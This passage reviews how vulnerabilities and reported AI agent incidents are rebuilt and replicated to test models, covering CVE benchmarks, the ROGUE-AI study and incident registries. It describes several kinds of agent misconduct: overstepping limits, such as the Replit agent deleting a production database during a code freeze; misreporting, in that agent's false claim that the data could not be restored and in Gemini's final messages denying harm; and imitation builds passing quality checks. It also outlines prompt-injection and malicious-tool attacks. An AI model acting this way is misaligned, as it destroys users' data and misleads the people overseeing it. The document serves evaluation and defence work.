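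Some collections also select by severity. CVE-Bench, a test of how well models attack web applications, includes only CVEs with a CVSS score of at least 9.0, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). This makes the selection as arbitrary as the scores. If somebody could rebuild EchoLeak, it would qualify with Microsoft's score of 9.3 but not with NIST's 7.5.

### Automated rebuilding

Rebuilding flaws by hand is slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specialists spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory errors, about ten hours each, and reproduced 54.9% of them. Several groups have since given the work to language models. Their results mostly concern ordinary software, but they show how little labor evaluators might need to build larger test collections for agents.

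Ullah and colleagues built CVE-Genie, which divides the job of reproducing a vulnerability among several models. Some models collect the public information, install the vulnerable version of the software, produce an exploit and write a program to check it, while others critique the work. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44.

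The critics mattered because models that failed to install a program often built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. In a trial on 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce, removing the critics cut successes to eight, and a model working alone reproduced none.

CVE-Genie's success also depended on the type of software. It reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and 58% of those in AI platforms (22 of 38), but only 18% of those in desktop applications. It works through a command line, so it struggles with flaws that require clicking through a graphical interface. It also failed on every CVE in the forum software Discourse, whose installation instructions were on an external site that the models couldn't open. A collection built this way favours open-source programs that are well documented and easy to install.

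Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, show how many reports can drop out along the way. They began with 38,201 vulnerability records, found enough documentation for 4,836, and kept 898 that they could test with sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors while a program runs. Their models built the software in 81.7% of these cases, produced a working exploit in 39.4% of the cases that got that far, and produced a working fix in 69.2% of the remainder. Multiplying the three rates gives

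0.817 × 0.394 × 0.692 ≈ 0.223,

which corresponds to the final 200 cases. These cost an average of $0.87 each to verify. They make up about 0.5% of the original records, and all are memory errors in programs written in C or C++. SEC-bench tests how well models attack and repair this software. The best agents in 2025 produced exploits for 18% of the cases and repairs for 34%, but those scores are too old to describe current models.

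Two later systems also reproduced more than half of the CVEs they attempted, though the four groups checked their successes in different ways.

| System | CVEs attempted | Reproduced | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | 841 | 428 (51%) | Language models as critics |
| SEC-bench | 898 | 200 (22%) | Runs before and after the fix, then manual inspection |
| CVE-Factory | 554 | 312 (56%) | Manual inspection |
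| NICE | 110 | 60 (55%) | A language model, with 12 successes inspected by hand |

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CVE-Factory* that their system claimed 499 successes, but 187 of them failed manual inspection. In 94 of the failures, the models had built an imitation of the vulnerable program. The model responsible for quality control was supposed to reject imitations, but it sometimes accepted the justification that building the real program would be too complex. The reported success rate of 66.2% excludes cases that Luo and colleagues considered impossible to reproduce.

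Nguyen and colleagues inspected 12 successes and found no false ones, but even if they had chosen the 12 at random, as many as one in five of all the successes could still be false. The low cost is more certain, at an average of $0.73 per attempt, or about $1.34 per success.

Because the reports are public, a model may have seen the answer during training. Luo and colleagues turned 190 of their cases, about 10% of them related to AI, into a benchmark for repairing flaws. They found that nearly every model did worse on flaws published after its release, which they attribute mainly to the models' familiarity with the older codebases and less to memorised fixes. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between older and newer flaws, but they compared only 15 of each. *CWE-bench* reduces the risk by keeping 150 of its 250 tasks private, but outsiders can't check those tasks.

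### Running a test and confirming a flaw

A rebuilt test that runs and prints an alarming message may still have reproduced the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited the artefacts (published code and data) of research that uses language models or agents to reproduce, exploit or repair known vulnerabilities. A search covering January 2023 to August 2026 produced 104 relevant papers. Chen distinguishes four levels of evidence:

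- available: anyone can download the artefact
- runnable: it completes its intended work, either unmodified or after small repairs to its environment
- signal-producing: it produces a sign of the flaw, such as a crash
- semantically confirmed: the sign matches the particular CVE, and disappears both with harmless input and on the patched version

Artefacts were available for 59 of the 104 papers. Chen tried 18 of the artefacts. Ten ran unmodified, and an eleventh ran after Chen installed missing software. For the two higher levels, Chen examined individual cases in one large artefact, a set of 102 CVEs that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino had rebuilt with language models in 2025. In the main round of 87 cases, 34 produced a signal, and in 23 of those the signal matched the behaviour the CVE describes.

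The patched version serves as a matched control, since a crash caused by the published flaw should stop once the developers' fix is in place. Chen reached a verdict on 30 cases, including four from an earlier pilot. The signal disappeared in 10 and persisted in 20. In one of the 20, a test for an OpenSSL flaw also crashed the fixed version because the script, which contains the comment "simulate vulnerability", forced the crash itself.

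Only two of the 102 cases passed every check. The other 100 were not necessarily worthless, since most never produced a signal and Chen could not complete every check on the rest. Of the 34 cases with a signal, 25 failed at least one check and seven had a check that was missing or did not apply. By Chen's standard, between two and nine of the 34 were genuine reproductions.

Even that range may be slightly too harsh. For some old packages, the software archives no longer carried a fix, so the "patched" copy may still have had the flaw. Chen counted these among the 20 failures, although a signal on such a copy is not evidence against the test. The results also come from a single collection, and Chen calls them exploratory. But no experiment was needed to see that in 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different CVE from the one on its folder. Some of those scripts did test a different flaw.

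Checking the patched version is clearly feasible, because Lee and colleagues required it for every case in SEC-bench, but it isn't sufficient. Luo and colleagues also required each test to detect the flaw before the fix and not after it, and 187 of their system's claimed successes still failed inspection. An imitation program with an invented flaw and an invented fix can pass that check.

Someone must therefore also confirm that the code is genuine. Liang and colleagues did this by hand for AgentXploit-Bench, but their admission criteria don't require a run on the patched version. Requiring one would improve the benchmark and take fairly little work, since the projects are open source.

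A faulty success check can also distort the results of a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities. According to *CyberEvolver*, an audit of CVE-Bench found that one check counted an attack as successful if a database command appeared in a log, even if the database had never executed it. The error could have overstated the performance of attacking models by 32.5%, and the benchmark's developers corrected it in a later version.

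### Figma's bounty reports

A company can rebuild flaws in its own hosted product, because it has the code and the private reports. Figma, which makes design software, has done this to test the AI agents that review its code. tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks* summarises the company's account. Figma assembled 66 real vulnerabilities, 46 from its bounty programme on HackerOne and 20 from incidents and audits. All had escaped both human reviewers and conventional scanning tools. Claude Code and Codex, running side by side, together caught 50 of the 66 (75.8%).

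This test evaluates defenders' tools and does not measure whether an outsider could hijack the reviewing agents. It shows that a vendor can turn bounty reports, which are normally filed away, into a test it reruns whenever it changes a model or an instruction. With 66 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 84%, so Figma could detect a large improvement but not a small one.

The set also measures only recall, the share of real flaws that the agents catch. Figma's engineers, quoted in InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026), warn that historical bugs "barely help with the precision you must fix first". Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. To measure it, the engineers labelled false alarms by hand in eight weeks of proposed code changes. They raised precision from 15% to 80%.

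Figma also updates the agents' instructions when it finds new bugs. If any of the 66 vulnerabilities influenced those instructions, the 75.8% would overstate how well the agents catch unfamiliar flaws. Outsiders can't check this, because the vulnerabilities are in Figma's own code.

The makers of hosted agents could use their bounty reports in the same way. They are better placed than anyone else to fill the gap that open-source benchmarks leave. For example, Microsoft could keep a copy of Copilot from before the EchoLeak fix, run the reported attack repeatedly on the old and new versions, and publish both success rates without releasing the attack text.

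## Controlled replications of reported agent incidents

People outside a company can't restore an old copy of its hosted product, but they can build a stand-in from the public account of an incident and check whether an agent makes the same mistake there. Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University did this for accidents as well as attacks in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Replication is harder for their framework, ROGUE-AI, than for tools such as CVE-Genie, because the harm depends on a model's decision, which can change from run to run. A single run that ends with a deleted database is therefore weak evidence about what caused the deletion, so the team ran each rebuild repeatedly and compared it with a copy that lacked only the reported cause.

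### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues break each report into the user's task, the environment, the hazard, the agent's action and the resulting harm. The hazard is the part of the environment that the report gives as the cause, such as a production path in a configuration file or an email containing an injection. The report is correct for a given model if the model causes the harm more often with the hazard than without it:

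effect = P(harm, hazard present) − P(harm, hazard removed).

The experimenter must decide when the hazard is present. If someone only observed companies, those with a risky database set-up might also be careless in other ways, and the comparison would mix the effects of the set-up with those of the carelessness.

The matched control keeps the task and whatever made the harmful action attractive. For a prompt injection, the control replaces the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length.

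OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), an estimated effect of 17.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be about four points either way if all the sessions were independent, but it is wider because each rebuild contributed several sessions. Mistakes unrelated to the hazard can't explain the result, because at the control rate, 357 sessions would have produced less than one case of harm on average.

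The comparison is fair only if the harm is possible with the hazard and impossible without it, and the two versions are otherwise the same. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran a deliberately reckless script, which had to cause harm in the incident version but in none of the controls. They also required that an ordinary way of doing the task lead to the hazard, and that every detail come from the report or its primary sources. A rebuild that fails these last two requirements can give a precise estimate for a different incident from the one reported.

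A state check determines whether harm occurred. The agent's own account would have been much less reliable, since the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* entry lists the harm, the parties and some broad categories, but gives hardly any detail about how it happened. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production,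 which is a likely cause.

In the rebuild, a user asks the agent to repair the executive search in a demo application under a code freeze. According to a project file, tests and production share a database, and the test set-up recreates the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore deletes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so running them deletes no production records.

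The five main models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Wang and colleagues compared such counts using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would divide the harmful sessions at least this unevenly. With no harm in 15 control sessions, harm in seven of 15 incident sessions gives a probability of 0.003, while harm in three gives 0.11. The researchers called a replication "supported" if the probability was below 0.05 after a correction for running many tests, and "suggestive" if harm occurred but the probability did not meet that threshold.

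The models behind the "about half" figure differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records in six main sessions or 60 later ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol deleted them in none of three sessions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three, so most of the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything in its three sessions.

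The rebuild may also have caused the harm in a different way than the original incident did. In screenshots described by heise online, Replit's agent stated that it had run a command to update the database after the database appeared empty, not that it had run tests. That statement is poor evidence because the agent was wrong about the backup. Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack noted, so outsiders can't determine what happened.

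The replication is therefore stronger evidence that a shared database is dangerous than it is evidence that this particular agent deleted the data by running tests. Replit's remedy fits that conclusion, since it now keeps development and production databases separate, which is close to the change Wang and colleagues made in the control.

### From 253 reports to 108 replications

ROGUE-AI used language models for most of its work. The models searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records. Seven incidents remained unconfirmed, and two others conflicted with their sources. In one of these two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion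 to human error.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 qualified for replication, mainly because an agent's own decision had caused the harm. Wang and colleagues sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause, picked the best-documented incidents from each class, and added others. They then used models to write 108 replications of 96 incidents. Because each rare class got at least one replication, the average harm rate doesn't describe a typical incident.

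Each of the five main models ran three times in every condition.

| Model | No attacker (48) | Prompt injection (43) | Malicious tool or package (13) | All, hazard present (108) | All, controls (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% | 19% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% | 31% | 1% |
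| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of sessions with harm, and the numbers in brackets count replications. The first three categories don't cover every replication, and two replications had no control.

Wang and colleagues stress that all five models caused more harm in replications without an attacker than in those with prompt injection. This is true, but the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is only one point, and the comparison leaves out malicious tools. When all 60 replications with an attacker are included, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused more harm with an attacker than without one, by margins ranging from slight to clear. On this evidence, accidents deserve as much attention as attacks, but not obviously more.

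Harm rates depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation, and differences between models for only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. A company choosing among these five could probably prevent more accidents by changing what its agent can access than by switching models.

Controls also helped test remedies. Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model had failed most often and added a note after every tool output. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, harm stayed between 83% and 98%, so the extra text alone did not explain the reduction. In practice, somebody has to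 know the hazard to write the warning, and a company that knew its tests could drop the production database would do better to separate the tests from the database.

### What the 89% counts

Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. A replication counts toward that figure if at least one of its incident sessions caused harm, including later sessions with other models and revised builds.

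| Standard | Replications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five main models caused significantly more harm than in the control | 32 | 30% |
| At least one of the five caused harm at least once | 57 | 53% |
| Any tested model caused harm at least once, in the original or a revised build | 96 | 89% |

The five main models did not reproduce the reported incident in the other 51 replications. Other models then read the transcripts to work out why. Four older or weaker models, including Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced the incident in 23 of the 51 without any change to the replication. Another 16 worked in later rounds after a builder revised them, and the remaining 12 failed.

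The 89% is reasonable evidence that the reported harm can happen in the way described, but it poorly predicts what a recent model will do. Trying more models and revising the build until something goes wrong resembles how a researcher develops an exploit for a talk, and raises the chance of at least one success for the same reason. The important difference is that Wang and colleagues published the failures and applied every revision to the control as well.

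### Rebuilding practitioners' exploits

Twelve of the replications concern prompt injection exploits that security researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Across the five main models, these replications caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions (1.1%).

The injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the other 58 did not test whether the model would resist it. This resembles the benchmark in which Shaw found that most attacks never reached the model. However, failed delivery explains little of the low rate. Even if both harmful sessions were among the 108, the rate among those sessions would be only 1.9%.

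Missing product details explain more of the failed reproductions. In four exploits, the harm depended on how the product's interface handles images in the agent's reply, and the first rebuilds lacked that feature. Later rounds reran eight of the 12 exploits. GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, reproduced five of them, while the main models each reproduced zero to four.

Zenity's attack on the Comet browser was among the incidents replicated successfully. It was one of five revised replications in which GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least five of ten incident sessions each, and in none of the 100 control sessions across all five. Zenity's own account gives no such count, but the replication tested a different model in an imitation of the browser.

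Attacks through malicious tools worked much more reliably. GPT-5.6-luna ran the attacker's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions when a user asked it to install a malicious add-on. In 30 of 30 sessions, it also sent mail through a server that secretly added a recipient. An agent has less reason to suspect these attacks because the user chose the tool.

Replications can also test the fixes that practitioners and vendors propose. One rebuilt exploit uses a tool that changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to the exact text of the tool's description, which the software rechecked at every use.

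### Why replications failed

The most optimistic explanation for the 51 failures is that models have improved. The 23 replications that worked unchanged with older or weaker models support this explanation, since only the model differed. They include the mistaken transfer of $441,000 from an agent's wallet, which Llama-3.1-8B repeated. But a small model can make the same error for reasons unrelated to the original agent's, and trying more models gives each replication more chances to succeed.

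A test of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 also points towards improvement. The model caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same set. That set may be unrepresentative, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to 30 other replications and a set-up error removed 15 more. Sonnet 5.5 is also an awkward model to test on the study's replications because Sonnet 5.5 agents built them.

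Incomplete rebuilding seems to explain why so few of the practitioners' exploits were reproduced at least as much as better models do. In the first round, the main models reproduced only one of the 12. After the revisions, the most easily misled of these models reproduced four of the eight that were run again, only one fewer than GPT-4.1-mini. The result of 2 in 180 therefore does not show how well current models would resist these exploits in the real products.

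A further check suggests that some builds were faulty. Wang and colleagues told an inexpensive model to follow every instruction it read, then ran it on the replications to see whether the harm could occur. The check flagged 44 of the 51 failures as doubtful, compared with 6 of the 55 supported or suggestive replications. However, 23 of the 51 failures worked unchanged with other models, so at least 16 of the 44 flagged failures had usable builds. A flag is therefore a good reason to read the transcripts, but it does not prove that a build was faulty. They ran the check only after the builds were finished, so it could not keep doubtful builds out of the results.

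EchoLeak shows why a failed replication can't refute a report. No model reproduced the attack in the rebuilt test, even after revisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected request as an attack and refused. But Microsoft had acknowledged the flaw and published it under a CVE number, so the rebuild, with these models, probably lacks something that made the original attack work.

### What reports leave out

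According to Wang and colleagues, incident reports seldom include:

- the model and its version
- the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions
- the software that connects the model to its tools
- the earlier conversation
- the tool output just before the harmful action

Reports also omit details of the product, such as how it displays images. Eleven of the 51 failed replications needed a detail of this kind, and eight of the 11 worked once a builder supplied it. Seven of the 12 that never worked involved destructive actions or cloud services. Their reports gave the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the builder had to guess. There is good evidence that omissions explain eight of the 51 failures, and they explain at most 18 (35%).

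Wang and colleagues don't make it entirely clear where the builders found the missing product details. The revision rules allowed the builders to restore only details stated in the report, but Wang and colleagues also say that the reports left these details out. If the builders inferred some of them from how such products usually work, the revised replications are partly educated guesses.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out useful but potentially sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. A victim may have good reason not to publish a conversation full of customer data. But the model version and the agent's permissions are much less sensitive, and even these would help someone trying to reproduce the incident.

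Incident reports also often lack information about safeguards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events. In 390 of them, the sources did not reveal how any safeguard had performed, so readers can't tell whether a defence failed or nobody had installed one.

### How far to trust one rebuild

Three runs per model can miss harmful behavior. A model that causes harm in 20% of sessions has about a 51% chance of causing none in three. Wang and colleagues reran 15 well-known replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna and found harm in exactly the same replications as before, though the rates were less stable. In one replication about unapproved edits to a wiki, harm occurred in one of the three original sessions and in 12 of the 30 later ones.

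The simulated setting is a bigger concern. Except in the product tests, all the agents ran in the same simple program, with a limit of 10 to 26 turns per task. On ten replications of destructive actions, Codex and Claude Code each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, while the same models in the simple program caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30, respectively. The similar rates are reassuring for coding agents, but no comparable check covered browsers or office assistants, the targets of most of Zenity's demonstrations.

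Because models wrote the replications, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol to rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as the agent, caused harm in 11 of 30 incident sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the existing ones. But the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated for only 6 of the 11 incidents, and they would have agreed on five or six if each had repeated about half of the incidents at random.

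Some of that disagreement probably comes from running each build only three times. Even so, the disagreement makes conclusions about any single incident much less reliable than the pooled rates. The builder's choices are part of the situation, which accounted for most of the variation in harm.

The controls also have faults. In seven replications, five of them supported, every control differed from the incident version in something besides the hazard. In two other supported replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm whatever the agent decided. Excluding all of these would leave 25 of the 32 supported replications. In a separate trial, reviewing models caught all eight builds with serious faults but also rejected 11 of 18 sound ones. Rejecting sound builds wastes work but does not make the results less reliable.

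Wang and colleagues have released the replications as a benchmark, so other people can correct the controls and add runs. Testing one model on the whole set cost them between $0.54 and $47 at list prices.

### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

The 199 eligible incidents include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products and 72 cases of harm in ordinary use. The rest come from vendors' evaluations and reports of attack campaigns.

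| | Demonstrated attacks | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
| With an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |

In the cases of real harm, the agent most often acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, or took a serious step that a human process would have held for approval. The most common result was data loss, whereas the demonstrated prompt injections most often led to data disclosure.

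Selection affects both columns. Security researchers look for attacks, bounty programmes pay for them and conferences present them, so nearly every demonstration has an attacker. A researcher would have trouble claiming a bounty for showing that an agent deleted the wrong folder by accident.

Accidents are easy to notice and describe. Lemkin knew at once that the data was gone and which agent had been working on it. Hijacked agents are harder to notice, and a company that finds one may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose one in ten accidents becomes public but only one in a hundred attacks does. Then the 62 reported accidents would mean there were 620 in total, and the ten reported attacks would mean there were 1,000. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the table can't establish that accidents are more common than attacks.

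The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Another model relabelled the 72 cases and agreed with the original labels in 66 of them on whether there was an attacker. Even if the original labels had missed an attacker in all six disputed cases, 56 of the 72 would still have had no attacker.

The rules for inclusion matter more. Kumar and colleagues recorded 81 cases of real harm in the registry's closest comparable group, where a system built on generative AI took the harmful action itself. Only 34 (42%) were failures without an adversary, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI's catalogue. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues left out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counted attack campaigns separately. Another is that the registry goes back to 2022. The finding that most real harm has no attacker therefore reflects one catalogue's definition of an incident as much as it reflects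 the world.

In both catalogues, demonstrations seldom involve real victims. Of the registry's 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, five caused real harm. In one of the five, a researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

A single prolific researcher can noticeably change such figures. Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, is the largest source in that comparable group of 336 records. None of its 75 records involves real harm, and removing them raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their counts to estimate failure rates or rank vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

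The contrast still helps test designers by revealing situations missing from attack benchmarks. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases in the registry's comparison contain an attacker's instruction, so none could detect a mistake like Replit's. Some evaluators have begun to test such situations. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in which sensitive data could leak even though every request was harmless.

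### Incident lists and replay tools

A registry is better suited to finding incidents worth testing than to explaining them. Kumar and colleagues require a source and a supporting quotation for every record, merge duplicate reports, and separate real harm from demonstrated capability, but they do not rerun any of the reported incidents.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is narrower. It covers 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, so an agent that deleted the wrong database by mistake would not qualify. METR scored each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how deceptive it was. Of the 44 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 18 from METR's own evaluations. These counts reflect who publishes such cases more than whose agents misbehave. METR cautions that public accounts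 often contain too little information to score a case confidently.

Replay tools start from a recording of what the agent did. Wang and colleagues describe one called Squidbrake, which reruns the commands from 12 incidents against its own safety rules. This can show that a rule would have blocked a particular deletion, but not how often an agent would attempt it, because no model chooses the action again during the replay.

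*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of each model or tool call an agent makes. A developer can later replay the saved outputs up to a chosen point and run new code from there. In one of the paper's six incidents, a trading tool treated a request for about $1,000 as an order for 1,000 shares and sold roughly $190,000 worth. The replay sends the same faulty order to the repaired tool, which should block it.

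In all six incidents, Chronicle's tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired version. Chawla and Koul built these small incidents themselves, with simulated model outputs, so the result confirms that the replay works but doesn't show how many real faults it would catch.

A recording could also remove much of the guesswork about causes. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies fixed rules to recorded events to reach a diagnosis, and gives none when essential evidence is missing. Its diagnosis was fully correct and supported in 85.8% of 120 test cases.

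Tools like these are most useful to the companies that run agents, because those companies hold the recordings. Replit, for example, could have replayed Lemkin's session to confirm that its new database separation would have stopped the deletion. It could then have run the same task many times with and without a shared database, using the original prompts that Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct.
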